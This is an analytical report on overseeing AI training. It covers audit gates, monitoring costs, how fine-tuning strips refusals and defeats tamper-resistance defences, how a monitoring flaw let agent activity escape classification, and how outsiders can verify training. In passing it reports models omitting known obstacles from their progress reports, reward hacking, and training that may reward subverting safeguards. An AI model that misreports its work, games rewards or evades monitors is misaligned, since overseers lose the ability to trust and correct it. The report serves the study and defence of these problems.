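The later a developer finds a fault, the more training it has to repeat. In a 60-day run, for example, the model might start to learn a serious hack just after day 20. If an audit finds the hack at the end, the developer has to return to the day-20 checkpoint, repeat 40 days of training and audit the model again. If the model had to pass a test every 10 days, the day-30 test could catch the hack, and the developer would repeat only 10 days of training.

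But the run's five gates would take time even if nothing were wrong. At two days each, they add 10 days, so they save time on average only if the chance of such a fault exceeds one in three. At half a day each, they add 2.5 days, and the threshold falls to about 8%. These estimates assume that the gates always catch the fault and that the developer still has a clean checkpoint. They also leave out harm during the run, which might justify slower gates.

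Many developers would rather patch a model than repeat weeks of training. For example, according to the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found in testing that both models had become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Such an adjustment is much quicker than a new training run, but thezvi considers the problem only partly mitigated.

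Pressure to pass an audit grows as the release date approaches, because by then the company has spent the training budget and may have promised the model to customers. OpenAI resisted that pressure with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it withdrew days before the month of its planned release. Its later decision to release GPT-6.2 is harder to judge. The GPT-6.2 system card reports that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. The problem may have been milder this time, so the release doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its standard. Such decisions are easier for others to check when the developer sets its failure thresholds before the audit.

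### Whether the costs favour the richest developers

eWeek argues that a 20% overhead will squeeze margins and make it harder for new companies to build frontier models. The percentage alone doesn't put a small developer at a disadvantage, since one that runs a tenth as much inference also pays a tenth as much for monitoring. The problem is the fixed costs, such as building the detectors, isolating the research network and keeping staff on call.

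Suppose these fixed costs come to $20 million a year for any developer. A company that monitors $500 million of inference then pays $120 million in all, or 24% of its inference bill. A company that monitors $20 million pays $24 million, or 120%. Smaller developers could reduce the difference by sharing monitoring tools or buying them from a supplier, and rules could exempt weaker models. OpenAI's August requirement covered RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Exempting companies based on their size would make less sense, because the size of the company doesn't make a dangerous model safer.

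One argument for the checks is that they cost less than late failures. The July incident supports this, since monitoring the evaluations where it began would almost certainly have cost less than the weeks of paused training and rebuilding. However, other developers can't judge from one incident how likely they are to have one themselves, and the September stop shows that monitoring doesn't prevent every pause.

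The reply is also weaker for a company with little money. A company can lose no more than it owns in a serious incident, so a small developer may have less reason to pay for prevention than a large one that could lose billions, even though the harm to outsiders would be the same. Mandatory insurance would be one way to strengthen the small developer's incentive.

Developers also watch each other. Days before OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic argued that it didn't need to slow down as long as its safeguards held, citing a 186-page risk report. The Next Web notes that both companies were preparing to list their shares, and that OpenAI didn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030. OpenAI says it won't pass the cost of its research monitoring on to customers, which adds to its losses. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine but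 expected its length and strength to depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause and said that pacing should give a company enough time to meet a safety standard, rather than a fixed delay. A fixed delay is easier for competitors to agree on and to check, but it can end before the developer has solved the problem. A standard ties the delay to the evidence and rewards developers that prepare early. It also gives a developer under pressure a reason to interpret the evidence generously, unless someone outside the company can check that evidence.

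## Whether later fine-tuning undoes what training built in

The checks described so far apply to weights that the developer controls. Later fine-tuning changes those weights and may weaken or remove a safeguard that took months to build. The possible remedies depend mostly on who runs the fine-tuning.

Many customers fine-tune a model for harmless reasons. An insurer might train one on its old letters so that the model writes in the company's style. This may accidentally weaken the model's safeguards, and the insurer has little reason to check whether it has.

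Some customers upload examples to the developer's own fine-tuning service, where the developer runs the training and lets them use the result without receiving the weights. A malicious customer can use the service too, but the developer can inspect both the data and the new model. People can train an open-weight model on their own computers with any data they like, and the developer may never find out.

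| Situation | Before fine-tuning | During fine-tuning | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's harmless fine-tuning | The developer can build in safeguards and warn customers | Whoever runs the training can mix in safety examples | The customer can repeat the safety tests |
| Fine-tuning through the developer's service | The developer can also screen the data | The developer can restrict what the training changes | The developer can test the new model, monitor its use and withdraw it |
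| Unrestricted fine-tuning of an open-weight model | The developer can build in safeguards and test how long they last | Only the person doing it has control | The developer can't recall the copies |

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues point out in *TamperBench* (2026) that defences applied during or after fine-tuning need someone in central control. An open-weight model therefore has only the defences its developer built in before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users will probably lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, and that the main concern is the few who are highly motivated. It adds that attackers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

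### Why trained refusals wear off

A model writes its reply one token at a time, and a refusal usually begins in a recognisable way, for example with an apology. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that standard safety training often changes mainly these first few tokens. To see why this matters, split the chance of a harmful reply into two parts:

P(harmful reply) = P(compliant opening) × P(harmful continuation, given a compliant opening)

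Suppose safety training cuts the chance of a compliant opening to 0.1% but leaves a 90% chance that a harmful continuation follows one. The model then gives a harmful reply to about 0.09% of harmful requests, which looks excellent in an audit. If fine-tuning raises the chance of a compliant opening to 80%, the rate rises to 72%, although the model has learned nothing new about the subject. If safety training had also cut the chance of a harmful continuation to 5%, the same fine-tuning would have produced a rate of only 4%.

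Real models lose their refusals about as easily as this example suggests. Several research groups have removed refusals with a few steps of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken them. One likely reason is that customers' examples mostly show the model answering directly, so training on them makes direct answers more probable in general.

Safety training can suppress unsafe text beyond the start of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of unsafe replies. Across three models, the average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with the paper's method. The models also became better at resisting attacks that supply the first words of the reply. But those attacks don't change the weights, so we can't infer from this result whether deeper training would survive fine-tuning.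 The model may also still have the dangerous knowledge, in which case an attacker only needs to make it willing to answer.

### How to read a durability curve

Durability is the amount of later fine-tuning that a safeguard survives. Developers often give it as a single number, such as 500 steps, but a curve is more informative. Let s(b) be the model's score on the restricted subject or behaviour after fine-tuning with budget b, and let s* be the score of a similar model without the safeguard. The recovered share is

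R(b) = (s(b) − s(0)) / (s* − s(0))

R is the share of the ability removed by a safeguard that fine-tuning restores. At R = 0 the safeguard is intact, and at R = 1 it has no effect left. Suppose a protected model scores 25% on a set of questions, the score expected from guessing, and an unprotected one scores 65%. If fine-tuning raises the protected model's score to 45%, it has restored half of the lost ability, so R = 0.5.

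The following curves are invented:

| Fine-tuning steps | Recovered under safeguard A | Recovered under safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 5% | 20% |
| 500 | 10% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 60% |

A developer who stopped testing at 500 steps would choose A, which collapses soon afterwards. B shows some recovery from the start but lasts much longer. If half recovery counts as failure, A fails between 500 and 1,000 steps and B between 1,000 and 10,000. *TamperTest*, a 2026 testing framework, monitors a model throughout fine-tuning and condenses the results into one figure, the tamper resistance integral. A single figure makes models easier to rank, but a developer still needs the curve to see a sudden collapse like A's.

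A fine-tuning step takes more compute on a larger model, so counting steps is a poor way to compare models of different sizes. The essay *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* therefore separates the compute an attack needs into the compute per step and the number of steps. Nobody can predict the total for a much larger model without knowing how both change with size.

The curve also depends on how hard the testers try. An attacker will use whichever attack works best, so the curve should show the highest recovery any attack achieved at each budget. Testers also need to repeat each attack, because the outcome depends partly on luck. If an attack has a 20% chance of working, someone who tries it five times has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8⁵).

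Finally, testers have to check that the attacked model still works. Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge. When they dropped this limit, one model became very willing to help with harmful requests, but its score fell from 59% to 18%, so it would probably be of little use to an attacker.

### Training against simulated attacks

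In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to build a safeguard that fine-tuning couldn't easily remove. Their method, TAR, includes simulated attacks in the training:

1. Give the model an ordinary safeguard, such as one that scrambles how it processes a dangerous subject.
2. Take the current weights and fine-tune them for several steps, as an attacker would.
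3. Measure how well the attacked version handles the dangerous subject, and adjust the original weights so that attacked versions do worse.
4. In the same update, train the original weights on ordinary text so that the model stays useful.
5. Repeat from step 2 with other simulated attacks.

If θ stands for the model's weights and θ′ for the weights after a simulated attack, TAR looks for the θ that minimises

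u × (average of L_attack(θ′)) + v × L_keep(θ)

L_attack is high when the attacked model has recovered the dangerous ability, L_keep is high when the original model has lost useful abilities, and u and v set the balance between them. The researchers disrupted only the attacker's first few steps when they designed L_attack to reward high prediction errors in the attacked model, but they eventually disrupted the whole simulated attack when they designed it to make that model's predictions as uncertain as possible.

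Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks and report that it withstood hundreds of steps. An earlier version of their paper claimed up to 5,000.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* how much these results depended on the test setup. They repeated three of the original attacks on the published TAR model, using the original code and running each attack five times with different random choices. In the original tests, the model's score on hazardous biology questions had stayed near 25% in two of the attacks and reached about 45% in the third. In the new tests, the highest-scoring run of every attack exceeded 60%, close to the score of the unprotected model. Another defence, RepNoise, failed in much the same way.

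Some of the other changes were even smaller. Changing the format of the questions, without any fine-tuning, raised an earlier TAR model's score from about 25% to over 45%. A later TAR model no longer had this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

The most damaging result was that fine-tuning the TAR model on text unrelated to the dangerous subject largely restored its hazardous knowledge. The text couldn't have taught the model those facts, so TAR must have made them harder to reach without removing them from the weights.

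Qi and colleagues also criticise the use of averages. The original paper's main result was an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variants of one approach on the same data. If 25 of 28 attacks left the score at 25% and three raised it to 65%, the average would be about 29%, which looks safe even though an attacker needs only one of those three.

Developers could limit their claims about whether safeguards survive fine-tuning, as safe makers limit theirs about break-ins. One standard rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A similar claim for a model would name the kinds of fine-tuning and the budget it covers. Even a limited claim can be valuable, since a safeguard that survives only harmless fine-tuning would still protect many ordinary customers.

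### The same problems in 2026

The rankings still depend partly on an attack's random starting point. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared RepNoise with a newer defence, BECON, and repeated two of its attacks with three random starting points. After one of these attacks, RepNoise's harmfulness scores were 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON's were all between 24.6 and 27.5. Lower scores are better, so RepNoise would have ranked higher on the first starting point alone, but its average was worse, at 32.3 against BECON's 25.6.

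In *TamperBench*, the broadest recent study, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, with up to 8 billion weights each, against nine kinds of tampering, trying many variants of each. They scored the models' replies to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fuller and more convincing compliance. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90, and smaller trials with models of 32 and 70 billion weights produced similar scores.

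Five of the 21 models had extra defences. The TAR model's worst score was 0.12 lower than the undefended original's, but it scored only about 18% on general knowledge even before an attack, compared with 45% for the original. The researchers then applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks.

The defences did better against weaker attacks. After the researchers tuned one defence, a weak attack scored only 0.07 on one model, down from 0.56 without the defence. On another model, the same defence reduced the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. These defences might help against accidents or half-hearted attempts, but a developer shouldn't release a dangerous model on the assumption that they will work.

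### How long a data filter lasts

*TamperBench* concentrates on refusals. Data filtering is meant to keep the knowledge out of the model, and it has lasted longer under fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had kept out of pretraining. They report substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times what methods applied to finished models achieved. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best of those methods last only several hundred steps when outside testers attack them.

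The filter's effect also lasted through harmless fine-tuning. Training the filtered models on encyclopedia articles didn't improve their knowledge of dangerous biology. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of a subject. Both results make sense if the filtered models had never learned the facts and circuit breaking had only hidden them.

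Circuit breaking did make it harder for a model to use dangerous information from its prompt, which filtering can't prevent. The researchers therefore combined the two methods, which together resisted several kinds of attack better than either did alone. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the relevant text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can find such text with a search tool could also read it without the model, so the model may add little in these cases.

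Filtering training data seems better at keeping a model from learning specific facts than at preventing general tendencies. In earlier studies, models trained on data filtered for toxic text didn't consistently resist fine-tuning any better than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise knowledge to explain a laboratory technique but can be rude or obliging without it. If so, filtering won't durably prevent a tendency like reward hacking.

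### The price of undoing a filter

Withstanding ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is much better than withstanding a few hundred, but the computing for ten thousand steps is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimates that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, and the essay on tamper resistance puts the figure at about $200. O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands.

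They think the data may be the bigger obstacle. The dataset they used for the attack, together with related datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. But this protection lasts only until somebody publishes a suitable dataset, after which attackers pay only for the computing.

The study of protein models tested the durability of data filtering in a field where most of the data is already public. The researchers, several of them from AISI, removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. They then fine-tuned each model on the removed proteins until it predicted viral proteins as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how much computing this took for one broad group of viruses, in units of 10¹⁸ operations. The dollar figures for the smaller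 models use the computing price from the paper's estimate for the largest one.

| Weights in the model | Computing for full recovery | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | less than 0.04 | less than $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

Undoing the filter cost more as the models grew, partly because larger models had lost more and needed more text to catch up. Rathi and Radford's experiments had suggested that larger models need less text. Between the two largest models, the cost rose roughly in proportion to size. If that continued, undoing the filter in a model with 300 billion weights would cost about $5,000 to $8,000, still very little compared with the cost of training it. That estimate extrapolates a long way from two points, and the researchers trained only one model of each kind.

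Recovery also took less computing for some viruses than for others. In the model with 650 million weights, it took less than half as much for the most worrying pathogens as for the group in the table. A developer that published only an average would hide this difference.

The study also shows how much the choice of s* matters. The researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model to predict the effects of mutations, using only non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed. Its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model before fine-tuning. But the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, and the gap between the two fine-tuned models was only about a fifth smaller than the original gap. The first comparison is more relevant to what an attacker can do with the model, and the second to whether the filter still has an effect.

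### Auditing the worst version of an open-weight model

An audit tests one set of weights, and its results apply to the model people use if the company serves those weights unchanged. When people can fine-tune the model, they may use versions the auditors never saw, which may lack the refusals the auditors measured. The *Singapore Consensus* therefore says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must consider malicious fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists evaluation under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

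Few developers seem to have done such assessments before mid-2025. That July, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that leading open-weight developers rigorously tested their models after removing the safeguards.

OpenAI did this a month later for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company acted as an attacker and trained private versions of the model to be as capable as possible in two areas of its Preparedness Framework: biology and chemistry, and cybersecurity. It then ran its usual tests of dangerous capabilities on these versions. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even with OpenAI's advanced training methods, the model did not reach the High level in either area. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the fine-tuned versions also did worse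 than o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High.

This kind of audit doesn't depend on refusals surviving fine-tuning. If the model stays below the danger threshold after a determined attempt to make it more capable, removing only its refusals shouldn't push it over. OpenAI skipped the early part of the durability curve and looked at how capable a well-funded attacker could eventually make the model.

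The result is still a lower limit, like any capability score. OpenAI probably had better methods than most attackers in August 2025, but people can keep the downloaded weights for years and apply methods and data that didn't exist then. A careful audit would also give the fine-tuned model useful documents and tools, because fine-tuning combined with supplied text defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*.

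OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. Another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level on most of its tests. The question is sensible because withholding a model does little good if attackers can download an equally capable one. But if every developer reasons this way, the risk can grow in small steps. If each of ten releases is 5% more capable than the best model before it, the last is 63% more capable than the starting point. The comparison is safer when the developer also applies a fixed limit, as OpenAI did with the High threshold.

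### Screening jobs and repeating the audit

A developer that runs a fine-tuning service can check every job. Attackers can get past a filter on the customer's data by writing examples that look innocent but still teach harmful behaviour, so *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) proposes an automated agent that inspects the dataset, questions both the original and the fine-tuned model, and assigns the job a risk level. Comparing the two models can reveal a change that isn't visible in the data.

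Comparing the original model with the fine-tuned one doesn't take many tests if the damage is large. Suppose the original complies with 1% of harmful requests and the fine-tuned model with 10%. With 200 requests, the developer would expect about 2 harmful replies from the original and 20 from the fine-tuned model. Choosing the requests is harder. Given Dubiński and colleagues' experiment with insecure code, it makes sense to include prompts in the same format as the customer's examples.

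The service can also restrict the training itself. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* proposes a training rule that penalises large changes to the first tokens of a reply. This lets the customer teach the model new content while mostly preserving its tendency to refuse. Anyone fine-tuning an open-weight model can leave the rule out.

Fully auditing every model that customers fine-tune would cost too much, so developers need rules for when to repeat an audit. A developer could run a short set of tests after any change to the weights, then do a full audit if the results moved by more than an amount fixed in advance. It could also require a full audit whenever the new training covers a restricted subject or teaches the model to use powerful tools. The same rules should apply to the developer's own updates, because a patch that makes the model more helpful can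 weaken refusals just as a customer's data can.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The law could require someone to check a modified model again. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it, has legal duties such as documenting the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Most fine-tuning uses far less.

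If the modifier can't estimate how much computing the original model took, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* puts the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk (the law's category for the most powerful models) and a third of 10²³ for others.

A modifier who crosses the threshold usually has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new data. For a model with systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says the modifier must meet all the obligations for such models and notify the Commission. The threshold doesn't apply to the original provider. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the provider's own later fine-tuning is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model.

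The rule spares ordinary customers the duties of a model developer, but the amount of computing used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to whether a safeguard has survived. *Deep Ignorance* trained each model on 550 billion tokens and then attacked it with 305 million. A third of the original computing would have covered about 183 billion tokens, 600 times as many as the attack used, and removing a model's refusals takes far less computing than undoing a data filter.

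A stricter reading may be possible. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the computing threshold as a rule of thumb and says the main test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A change that took little computing but made a powerful model much more dangerous might meet that test. But the Commission's FAQ ties the exceptional cases specifically to the computing threshold, so a developer can't count on the law to make a modifier repeat the audit.

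## Proving to outsiders that a check was run

A rule that requires a check is worth little if nobody outside the company can tell whether the check took place. Audits are easier to verify because others can repeat them. Outsiders who doubt the audit of an open-weight model can download the weights and repeat it, and the developer of a closed model can let a second team test the same weights. Nobody can simply repeat a check run during training, because the weights have since changed.

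Suppose the developer of our coding model says that it penalised hacks in the reward, had staff monitor the whole run, and paused the run at day 30 until tests showed few enough hacks. An outsider can't confirm any of this from the final weights, so they need records from the run and a reason to believe those records.

How much the records can prove depends on the kind of check. A penalty changes the weight updates, so someone who repeats part of the training can see whether the saved checkpoints fit a run with the penalty or one without it. Monitoring doesn't change the updates, so repeating the training can't reveal whether anyone was watching. For a gate, the records have to show that the test result came before training continued.

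### Re-running parts of the training

In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a scheme called proof-of-learning. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records the settings and the order of the data. A verifier later loads one checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If W is the checkpoint the developer saved and W′ the one the verifier computed, the verifier accepts when

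‖W − W′‖ ≤ δ

that is, when the distance between them is within a tolerance δ. The tolerance can't be zero, because different chips round numbers slightly differently and the differences grow from step to step. To save computing, the verifier repeats only the stretches in which the weights changed most.

In 2022 and 2023, other researchers produced records that passed verification but described training nobody had done. Anvith Thudi and colleagues also showed that different data can produce nearly the same weight update, so a record that passes doesn't prove which data the developer used.

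In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud tried to close these gaps. In their method, the developer commits to the data and checkpoints by handing over each file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing useful about the contents but changes if anyone alters the file. The method also fixes the random numbers that determine the order of the data, so that the developer can't choose a convenient order.

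The verifier can then test the record by using a model's temporary improvement on text it has just trained on. If the record places a document in the latest stretch of training, the next checkpoint should predict that document better than comparable text the model hasn't trained on. The researchers report that their checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time, but they tested the checks on language models much smaller than those developers release now.

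Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier has to choose a sample. If the developer falsified a share f of the segments and the verifier repeats k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is about

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

In a run with 1,000 segments, repeating 60 of them takes about 6% of the original computing. If 50 segments are false, the verifier has a 95% chance of finding at least one, but if only one is false, the chance is 6%. Spot checks could easily miss a few hundred poisoned documents, because these could fit into a single segment. The developer also has to store the checkpoints. At 14 bytes per weight, a reasonable figure for a checkpoint with everything needed to resume training, 1,000 checkpoints of a model with 100 billion weights take up 1.4 petabytes.

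Even a perfect record covers only the training that the developer declares. Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to detect undeclared runs. In his design, chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in their memory. An inspector can then examine a sample of chips and ask the developer for a training record that matches each fingerprint. This works only if chip makers build in the function and somebody tracks where large numbers of chips are, so it requires far more from governments and industry than a developer's own log does.

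Megha Srivastava and colleagues (2024) reproduced a training run exactly on three types of graphics chip by training in higher precision than they needed and recording certain rounding decisions. Requiring an exact match leaves no margin of error for a forger to exploit. But their largest model had only 117 million weights.

RL is harder to repeat, because the model's attempts are partly random and depend on tools and outside software. A verifier can instead start from the recorded attempts, score them again with the same graders and recompute the weight update. For the coding model, this would show whether the penalty for hacks entered the reward. The verifier also has to establish that the checkpoint produced those attempts. TOPLOC, a method Jack Min Ong and colleagues published in 2025, addresses this by storing a compact fingerprint of the model's activations alongside the output. Prime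 Intellect, a company organising an RL run that year, used it to check attempts generated on contributors' computers. An outsider who wants to check the organiser also needs the weights, or has to trust someone who has them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can convince others that it carried out a computation correctly without showing them the inputs. The developer would commit to the training data and the starting weights, and publish a proof that the stated algorithm turns them into the final weights. The proof covers every step, including any data filter in the algorithm, so verifiers don't need to rely on sampling.

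Producing such a proof is very slow. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented one of the more efficient systems, Kaizen, in 2024. Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million weights, learning from 16 images at a time. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years to prove, and large language models have thousands of times as many weights. Verifying the proof took about 130 milliseconds, so outsiders could easily check it once the developer had produced it.

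The table compares the four schemes.

| Scheme | What the developer commits to | What the verifier checks | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Checkpoints, settings and data order | Selected segments, within a tolerance | False segments nobody repeats, or false data behind a plausible update |
| Checks on training data (Choi and colleagues) | The same, plus the data and the source of randomness | Selected segments, and whether checkpoints remember the stated data | Small additions to the data |
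| Fingerprints saved by chips | A training record for each fingerprint | Whether every sampled fingerprint has an explanation | Training on chips nobody tracks |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Data, algorithm and starting weights | Every step, through the proof | Anything the proof doesn't cover, such as training done afterwards |

None of these schemes proves that the check was any good. A developer could prove beyond doubt that it applied a detector to every attempt, even if the detector missed most hacks. The schemes also don't cover what people do. A log can prove that an alert existed at a certain time, but not that a person read it and thought about it.

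### Matching the audited model to the one in use

An auditor can record the hash of the weights it tested. Any user of an open-weight model can then compute the hash of the downloaded file and compare it with the auditor's. Users of a hosted model never see the file, so they have to trust the developer's claim that the servers run the audited version.

The developer might run something other than the audited model for an innocent reason, such as compressing the model to save computing or applying a late patch. Changes to the instructions or tools around the model can also alter its behaviour, even when the hash still matches. Someone who holds the audited weights can check by repeating a sample of real answers and comparing the probabilities of each token. Zero-knowledge proofs are also closer to being usable for checking a deployed model than for checking training. A 2024 system called zkLLM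 could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, which is still too slow for a chat service.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on models in use. The commercial technology needed for 15 of them is already in production. But Ansari finds that these 15 are ready only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has at most moderate skill. A company could lie about which model it is running or undermine the evidence meant to identify it, and none of the 20 methods was adequate against a highly capable state running the model. The ratings are one person's judgement, although a second rater gave the same rating for five of the seven methods he checked.

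### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can also learn what happened in a training run by sending people into the company. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a proposal led by the research organisation GovAI. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work. They can check things no cryptographic scheme covers, such as whether a monitor was switched on or what staff did after an alert.

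METR carried out the first one in March 2026. According to METR (2026), its employee David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring and security systems that Anthropic uses for its internal agents. He found several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on sabotage risk. One could cause the system to misclassify an agent's activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. Charnock and colleagues report that METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence for working on site, though it comes from one person who examined only some of the systems. The public learned little at first, because the 26-page report went to Anthropic and a redacted version went to some of METR's staff. METR (2026) added more detailed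 findings in May.

In the same months, METR tried a broader but less intrusive exercise. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought.

In the second embedded assessment, which followed the Hugging Face breach, evaluators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. The first transcripts they received were limited, so they asked for a fuller set and got it. But they couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, so their findings depended partly on what OpenAI chose to hand over, although being on site made it easier to notice gaps and ask about them. There was also so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often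 unreliable.

Reviews of this kind can change what a company says in public. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research, and said it expected Anthropic to update the public report along the lines the second version anticipated. In a later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. An outsider with only the public report would have had trouble reaching that second conclusion.

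### What followed the pledges of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. The two companies have done this in different ways.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in defined categories. METR may say publicly whether it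 considers the redactions justified.

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access. The company plans three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at this level. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement to the supervision of large banks, where examiners work on site. The comparison is fair on access, but bank examiners work for a regulator, and the bank doesn't choose them.

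OpenAI signed its agreements a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, whose work differs a lot in how much it can reveal about training:

- METR examines misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far. It can sample checkpoints, recorded attempts and the records of the misalignment monitors, and within the agreed limits it sets its own priorities.
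- Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Among other things, they investigate whether training rewarded models for subverting their safeguards.
- Transluce, another research organisation, reviews the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the pilot lasts six weeks.
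- Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, helps OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs.

If all six Apollo evaluators work full-time, they will put in about 35 times as much work as METR's single evaluator did at Anthropic. METR's assessment of an OpenAI run comes closest to verifying in-loop checks, because METR has both the recorded attempts and the monitoring records. It could review some of the attempts itself and see whether the monitors had flagged the bad ones. But the assessment covers only that run, so it can't show that OpenAI monitors its other runs equally well.

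Critics doubt that this is the access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, called the scopes very narrow in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

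The restrictions on conversations matter most for monitoring and gates, since staff know whether people took an alert seriously or approved a test result without scrutiny. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation of a related rule, under which Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against publishing gossip, but it also lets OpenAI keep an awkward account out of the report, although Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks the assessors are well chosen, but considers Altman's September commitment unmet.

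### Secrecy, cost and independence

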